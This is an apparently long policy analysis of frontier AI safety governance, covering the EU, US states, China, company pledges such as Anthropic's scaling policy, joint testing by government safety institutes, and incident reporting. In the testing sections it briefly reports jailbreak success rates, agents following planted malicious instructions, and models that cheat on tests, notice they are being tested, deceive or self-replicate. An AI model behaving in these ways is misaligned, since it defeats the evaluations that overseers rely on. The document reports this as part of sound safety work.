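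The critics have a better case that the laws demand too little, since a law modelled on what companies already do won't require much more of them. To meet objections, California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. Anthropic supported the final version, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other industry bodies still opposed it. The law usefully stops large developers from quietly abandoning their current practices, but it gives them little reason to improve.

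### How far one jurisdiction's law reaches

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, so an American company that wants European customers has to assess its model by European rules. It will rarely train a separate model for Europe, because training is so expensive, so customers everywhere benefit from any fixes it makes after testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might indicate what the world will come to expect of frontier developers.

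The EU's AI Act also covers Meta and xAI, which have not taken part in the Hiroshima reporting framework. xAI agreed in July 2025 to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Meta refused to sign any of the code, but the Act still applies to the models it offers in Europe. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the code.

This reach has several limits, one of which concerns models that a company keeps for its own use. The AI Act's main duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, so a model used only internally can fall outside them. That is a serious gap if a company uses an unreleased model to write its code or do its research. California and New York do better, because they require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the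 summaries are confidential, and the developer chooses what to assess.

Thresholds also limit which developers the state laws cover. California and New York cover only models trained with at least ten times as much computing power as the EU's default threshold. A developer that trains efficiently could build a dangerous model with less computing power than the states' threshold, and the committee analysis of SB 53 predicted that efficiency would improve. The $500 million revenue test leaves out other developers. Industry groups complained that it would exempt small companies with powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These groups had an interest in having the law apply to other companies, but Newsom's expert panel had already raised the same concern.

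A Chinese developer with customers only at home can ignore the AI Act, and a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a company without European staff or assets. Even when a foreign developer offers its product in Europe, a regulator can remove only part of it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek under privacy law to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's weights remained free to download.

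### China's rules

China's binding interim measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before the G7 published its code, so they can't be a copy of it. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This leaves a gap for internal models similar to the one in EU law.

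On paper, China also requires evaluation before release. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard gives instructions for testing the model that are more specific than anything in the Hiroshima code or SB 53. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and samples the model's answers, at least 90% of which have to be acceptable.

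But most of those risks concern what the model writes, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. Some overlap with European concerns, but the pass mark doesn't measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. The measures contain no specific duty to protect model weights and don't require developers to publish their test results. China and the EU can both stop a company from releasing an untested chatbot, but the AI Office would learn very little from a Chinese registration file about the dangers the EU's safety chapter was written to address.

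## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and other company pledges

Three Chinese developers have promised to guard against dangers of that kind by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed. Very few other texts on frontier safety have signatures from companies in both the United States and China.

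### Four summits

Seoul was the second of four AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes as a conversation about the existential risks of frontier AI. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit, but China did not join them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended without shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to endorse its declaration. A year later, 89 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). By then the agenda had moved from safety towards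 spreading and using AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That shift probably made the declaration easier to endorse.

### What companies promised at Seoul

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep it below the thresholds, a commitment with no equivalent in the Hiroshima code.

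Each company sets its own risk thresholds, so a developer that wants to release a risky model can choose a high threshold and still comply with the text. Nobody is responsible for checking compliance, and the commitments attach no penalty to a breach.

The first 16 signatories included most of the large American developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more companies, including China's MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government last updated its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent are not on the list, so the commitments cover only a small part of China's frontier AI development.

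### How many kept the promise

METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline, and its count was still 12 in December 2025. xAI's framework was only a draft in March. The company said it would finish it within three months and took about six.

The eight companies without a framework included IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories. The commitments therefore reached the first stage of the five-stage scale in both the United States and China, but by that count the Chinese firms had not reached the second.

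The evidence that companies changed their conduct is better for the Seoul commitments than for the Hiroshima code. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first ones in early February 2025, just before the deadline. The deadline very likely explains the timing, but publishing a framework is much easier than holding back a model.

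The frameworks are also rather thin. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria may be too demanding for AI, because those industries have decades of accident data, but the researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in the other frameworks. Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which was a major part of what they promised at Seoul.

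The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades companies on safety more broadly. Its experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in December 2025 and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or lower.

### Scoring the White House pledges

The most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises examines an older set, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They covered red-teaming, information sharing, model weight security, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

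Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for documents that the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

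The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92%, but many got full marks because they don't make images or audio. The average among the eight that do was 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible. Three companies got the highest score, 66.7%. Because the commitment has three indicators, the other two companies can't have scored more than 33.3% each.

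In the scores for information sharing, all 16 companies got the point for joining a forum where they could share information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the point for a forum that discloses information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they gave the institute access to their models.

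A company can score low without having broken a promise, because the companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and one with excellent security might sensibly say little about it. High scores also don't show that the pledge had any effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future pledges be more precise and require companies to publish evidence, for instance in a report after six months.

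The White House didn't take much of this advice when it obtained its next pledge. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. These are useful promises, and California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53. But the accord is one page long, which leaves little room to say what an auditor may see or what happens if the auditor objects. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as an example of working with companies instead of regulating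 them.

### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It was built on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

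Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's detailed safety goals are now in a public "roadmap", and the company describes them as targets it will grade itself on rather than "hard commitments". The policy also newly requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, to have outside experts review it.

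Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. The second reason is that governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. The third is that one company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. For example, a RAND report found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights is "currently not possible".

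The company was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One would expect this if developers are in the prisoner's dilemma over early release. A company that promises to pause whatever its rivals do has agreed to accept its worst outcome, pausing while they continue, and it becomes more tempted to withdraw the promise as the pause gets closer.

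The problem with testing may matter more than the competition problem for agreements between governments. A regulator could solve the competition problem by making every developer pause at the same threshold, but that wouldn't help much if nobody could tell which models had crossed it.

Anthropic has also made many smaller changes. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it amended the policy so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision and says the earlier text already excluded insiders working for a state. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research. Each change may well have been an improvement, but each time Anthropic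 was revising requirements that it had to meet itself.

The research threshold concerns whether AI assistance has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But it is hard for outsiders to check a pledge that depends on thresholds if a company can give different answers about whether it has met them.

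Then, at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This came nine months after the company had dropped its promise to pause. The current pause doesn't show that the earlier promise was unnecessary, because the 2023 text also covered training and Anthropic can end the current pause whenever it likes. Amodei doesn't treat voluntary action as sufficient either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws on risk assessment, audits and the speed of development.

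Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows for competition. Since April 2025, its framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is more honest than an unconditional promise that the company wouldn't keep, but one careless developer could lead others to loosen their safeguards.

### Two Chinese texts

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, none of which had signed at Seoul. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and invest in research on frontier safety.

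Much of the Chinese pledge matches the Seoul text, and it covers more of China's leading developers. But it omits the Seoul commitments that could stop a company from launching a product: setting thresholds for intolerable risk, publishing a safety framework and holding back a model that is too dangerous.

A different Chinese document does contain those parts. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" as thresholds for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

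The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for dangers including cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, though several were in the yellow zone for some risks. These results are well over a year old, a long time for frontier models.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Shanghai framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
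| Who stands behind it | 20 companies | 17 companies | A laboratory and a consultancy |
| Safety testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company sets its own | None | Red lines for several risks |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Promised | Not mentioned | Recommended |

The Shanghai framework is closer to Anthropic's 2023 policy than to anything in Chinese law, so technical experts on the two sides seem to have fairly similar ideas about which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. That makes compatible testing look more feasible. The framework is much weaker evidence of what Chinese companies will do, because it is a proposal that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. The laboratory also has less to lose from a strict red line than a company that depends on selling its models.

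### New Delhi and Dumfries House

Companies have committed to less in more recent pledges. At the New Delhi summit, frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam and Soket signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as two voluntary commitments. The first is to help governments understand how people use AI, including its effects on jobs. The second is to test models in more languages and local contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. This testing could help safety a little, since safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages. Neither commitment limits which models a company may release.

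The ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are broader still. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, humans should remain accountable, and work at the frontier should be prudent. They don't aim to "prescribe a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

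It isn't clear whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation says only that participants from these and other companies contributed to the principles. It names no Chinese company.

### Can anyone hold a company to its pledge?

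Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that critics can use them against a company. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) makes this case for the Dumfries House Principles, which carry no penalties but which others could later quote back at the companies.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their reading, and Google faced no consequence beyond some bad publicity.

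An earlier promise, made at Bletchley, was more specific but not obviously more effective. Four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

There is a separate dispute over whether a company should be free to revise its pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending Anthropic's rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge a revision on its merits and not assume that any change is bad. Its author would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if they had expected revising it to be so hard. The argument is serious because early policies are partly guesses, and a company that can't correct its guesses will make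 very cautious promises.

But critics had relied on the original wording. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter replied that Anthropic could have said from the beginning that its commitment depended on other companies making similar ones. Instead, Anthropic employees had told the commenter that the policy would change as they learned more. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now think safety commitments from AI companies are worthless.

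That last view goes too far, because the frameworks gave legislators something to build on, and large developers now answer to authorities in California and the EU for their frameworks. A developer can still weaken its framework under California's law, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A pledge can become a standard once someone other than the company has the power to enforce it, but until then the critics are mostly right that the company can rewrite it.

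Conditional pledges might do better in the meantime, but only if rivals can tell when one of them has cheated, as in the repeated game. Under the Seoul commitments they usually can't, because a company that releases a dangerous model can say that the risk was below its own threshold. A common threshold would fix part of this, but China was not among the governments that promised at Seoul to work on one.

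As a smaller first step, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI could publish the frameworks they agreed to write, perhaps using the Shanghai red lines as a model. This wouldn't require a new agreement, and American developers could at least see where some of their Chinese competitors say they would stop.

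## Joint testing of frontier models by government institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, partly so they don't have to rely on developers to tell them whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU linked their institutes in a network, which has since run three joint tests and published a guide to testing. Its members still have no common rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

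### A network without China

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. China did not sign that statement and has never been a member of the network. The network therefore includes two of the three chief rival jurisdictions, along with Kenya and Singapore, which belong to neither the G7 nor the G20.

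In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a "re-focus" on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The trade publication MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

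The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says Washington wants the network to produce practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members may see the network differently, but China is unlikely to join a group that its main rival describes in those terms.

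The renaming changed the work less than one might expect, because the network had concentrated on measurement from the start.

### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two as agents and two as judges, plus two for hacking (all unnamed) |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Refusing harmful requests | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
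| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |

The United States took part only in the first exercise, with Britain and Singapore. The three institutes wanted to know whether they would all get the same scores, so they chose easy material, including school maths problems and reading questions on which leading models already scored near the top.

The institutes' results did not match at first. In maths, Singapore's score for the model was more than six points below the American one. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the testers shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

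The gap in reading scores was more awkward because it came from different ways of prompting the model, not from a mistake. The model scored 73.3 when Britain gave it basic instructions and no examples, and 77.5 when Singapore added four examples. It scored 82.7 when the Americans spent longer on the instructions and asked it to reason step by step. Britain's score may be closer to what a casual user would see, while the American score may be closer to what someone who works at it can achieve, which usually matters more for a dangerous capability.

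The next exercise tested whether safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards). On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards worked slightly less well in most other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

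Marking the answers was itself a problem. The institutes used a third model to judge them and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Typically, the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge model rated the answer safe because of the warning.

Some disagreements came from differences between countries' laws. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian annotators found that it did not work as a test in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

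In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two models behaved safely on only about 46% and 23% of the fraud and data-leak tasks. Automatic judges did worse than on chat, disagreeing with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Humans also disagreed among themselves, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Singapore and South Korea later ran a joint follow-up test of whether agents leak data during ordinary office work (Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

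Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes. They gave two open-weight models 119 puzzles from two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Several changes mattered less than they had expected:

- Rewording the instructions had no significant effect.
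- Nor did taking away one tool, because the models found ways round it, though they needed far more text to do so.
- Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes.
- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. (The report's closing summary has the two the wrong way round.)

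Faults in the tests may have mattered more. The instructions for one puzzle were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. An institute that doesn't check for such faults could therefore report that a model is safe when the test was broken.

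I wouldn't rely on the reassuring results to judge today's models. The two models in the hacking tests were fairly weak and often got stuck in loops, so extra text didn't help them. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit on text could hide what stronger models can do.

### The 2026 guide and what it leaves out

In February 2026 the members published a short list of points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). Much of the list is uncontroversial. For example, the members agreed that testers should have a clear purpose, document their methods and state their uncertainty. They had not agreed on how much information to share or how uniform test reports should be.

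In July the network, now known as NAAIMES, followed with a more useful guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells testers to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, so that the results don't overstate the model's ability. It also tells them to keep full logs, check automatic judges against humans, and look for signs that a model has cheated or noticed that it is being tested. It recommends recording which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform quite differently on different servers. Several of these recommendations address problems the institutes had themselves run into, which is good evidence that working together changed how they test.

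But the guide covers only automated tests, mainly of what a model can do when it answers questions. It leaves out the tests that matter most for frontier safety: tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

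### One model, two verdicts

Two institutes could follow the guide faithfully and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both test the same model on 100 hacking tasks and consider it dangerous if it solves at least 50. The model always solves 20 of the tasks, has a 20% chance of solving each of another 40 on any one attempt, and never solves the remaining 40.

Institute A allows one attempt per task, so it can expect the model to solve 20 + (40 × 0.2) = 28 tasks. Institute B allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all ten attempts at one of the middle 40 tasks fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model will probably solve about 36 of those 40.

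| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved, on average | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 | Below the threshold |
| 5 | 47 | Below the threshold |
| 10 | 56 | Above the threshold |

The numbers above are invented, but the pattern is plausible. On one 79-task benchmark in the third exercise, one model solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45.

Agreeing to make ten attempts wouldn't be enough, since an institute that averages the ten still gets 28. The right choice depends on the threat. Institute B's method better represents an attacker who can retry without consequence, while Institute A's better represents one whose first failure sets off an alarm. The guide recommends that testers choose a method that fits their purpose and document it, but it doesn't specify one.

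If Institute B shares the record of every attempt, Institute A can calculate its figure of 28 from it. Institute B can't calculate its figure from Institute A's record, because one attempt per task isn't enough to tell which failures were bad luck. Governments that can't agree on a scoring rule could therefore still agree to make enough attempts at each task and exchange the logs.

### Access before release

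Institutes learn little about the next frontier model from a joint exercise on a public one. They need the developer's help to test a model before its release, and the British and American institutes have obtained this help through agreements with individual companies.

The US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. That November, the US and British institutes published results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had tested before Anthropic released it. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes them as saying they ran "separate but complementary tests", covering biology, hacking, software and safeguards. This was closer to sharing results than anything the wider network has done, but the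 public did not see the results until the month after the release.

The Trump administration has renegotiated the two American agreements and in May 2026 added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and officials from across government can take part in the testing, including on classified systems. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

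The agreements are also meant to inform the US government about "the state of international AI competition". That aim is reasonable, but it gives other countries a reason to doubt that Washington would share what it learns.

American testing has also become less open. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing how well American models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later it still hadn't published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had a new director in May, but by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were also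 reporting informally to a White House office, which PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes as a concern for its independence.

Britain's access to unreleased models depends partly on the US government. Sometime before October 2026, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Few governments trust each other more than the British and American ones, and the British institute is among the most experienced in the world. If even that institute can risk losing access, a Chinese institute has very little chance of getting it.

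Private auditors might be easier for several governments to rely on. The companies behind September's White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Whether a foreign regulator should believe these auditors depends on the terms under which they are hired. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out minimum conditions, including that auditors control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and never take a payment that depends on what they find.

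### American tests of Chinese models

The United States also tests Chinese models, but without Chinese cooperation. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with several American ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

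CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because DeepSeek publishes their weights. The findings on safeguards were useful to anyone thinking of using the models, and DeepSeek could have used them to fix the problem. But CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI is part of the US government and chose the benchmarks, so Beijing would hardly accept its results as neutral, even if they are correct. Washington would be just as suspicious of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of American models.

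American and Chinese testers don't have equal access to each other's models. American officials can download many leading Chinese models and remove their safeguards. Chinese testers can do the same with open American models, but they can use the strongest American models only as customers, if at all, and with the safeguards on. An agreement under which each side tests whatever it can get would therefore suit the United States better than China.

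### When one state could accept another's result

Governments already accept each other's safety tests in other fields. Under an OECD system that dates from 1981, a chemicals regulator must accept data from a laboratory in another participating country if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and principles of good practice. National inspectors check that laboratories follow these principles. The system saves companies from repeating the same tests in every market. A similar system for frontier AI would need at least five things.

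The first is a common protocol, which would have to be detailed, as the example above shows. It would need to fix the tasks, tools, number of attempts, text limits and scoring, or at least require enough raw data for another institute to apply its own rules. The 2026 guide is a start for simple tests.

The testing institute also needs access to the right model. A developer could give it an early version and release a different one, or supply a version with its safeguards on. An institute that accepts another's result would have to know which version the other tested and under what conditions.

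Secrecy makes joint testing harder. A good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons contains questions that governments don't want to publish, and developers could train their models on any that leak. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold such questions and the details of successful jailbreaks. Allies can exchange this material under their existing rules for sharing secrets. Rivals could exchange only a verdict and a description of the method that reveals little.

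A verdict given without its supporting evidence is useful only if the testers are competent and free to report bad news. Before relying on each other, two institutes could check competence fairly easily by testing the same open model and comparing scores, as the network did in 2024. Independence is harder to check. CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House would worry a foreign regulator even if nobody has ever altered a result.

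Finally, joint testing needs a rule for what happens after a bad result. Under the EU's code of practice, a bad result can block a release, whereas the American agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If American testers found a model dangerous, the EU would have to decide for itself whether that justified keeping it off the European market, and nothing obliges the US to tell the EU about the finding.

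It would be much easier for governments to agree on a weaker arrangement, in which they accept each other's evidence but judge the risk themselves. The EU's code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a well-documented British test could plausibly count as part of a developer's evidence in the EU, with the AI Office judging the risk by European rules.

### Prospects for methods, results and thresholds

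The prospects for shared methods are good. Agreeing on how to test is mostly a coordination problem, and the members have made progress on it despite a change of government in Washington and a change of name. China could use much of this work without joining, since the guide is public and the institutes have published their multilingual prompts online, including those in Mandarin. There is also some political interest: the United States and China plan to exchange testing practices, and the Paris Call includes a promise of a common evaluation framework. But agreement will get harder once test results have consequences. A government that wants to protect a leading model may then use scientific arguments to justify allowing only one attempt. Some methods will also stay secret, because the best way to draw a dangerous capability out of a model is also useful to an attacker.

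Close allies can realistically share results, as the Claude test showed, but this depends on the goodwill of the American government and a few American companies. The rest of the network has less to offer in return, because few of its members have frontier developers. I expect the United States and China to exchange full results only on models whose weights are already public, which would not require either to reveal an unreleased model. This would still be useful, because both governments have reason to know how easily a criminal could misuse a model that anyone can download.

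Governments are unlikely to agree on shared thresholds. The Seoul promise to work on them produced none, and the network's guide doesn't address them. Better measurement would help, but governments that agreed on every measurement could still disagree about how much risk to accept. A threshold that delays a release also creates a prisoner's dilemma, so each government would want proof that the other was holding its own developers to it. Until such proof exists, a testing agreement could probably do no more than get each side to report results on the same scale and state its own threshold.

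## Sharing news of AI incidents across borders

Even good tests will miss some dangers, so governments also need a way to tell one another when something goes wrong. The United States, China and the EU have no duty to warn one another. However, the EU, China, California and New York require companies to report some incidents to their own authorities. The OECD has written definitions of AI incidents and a reporting form that any government could use.

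### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. AI hazards, which include near misses, are events that "could plausibly lead" to such harm.

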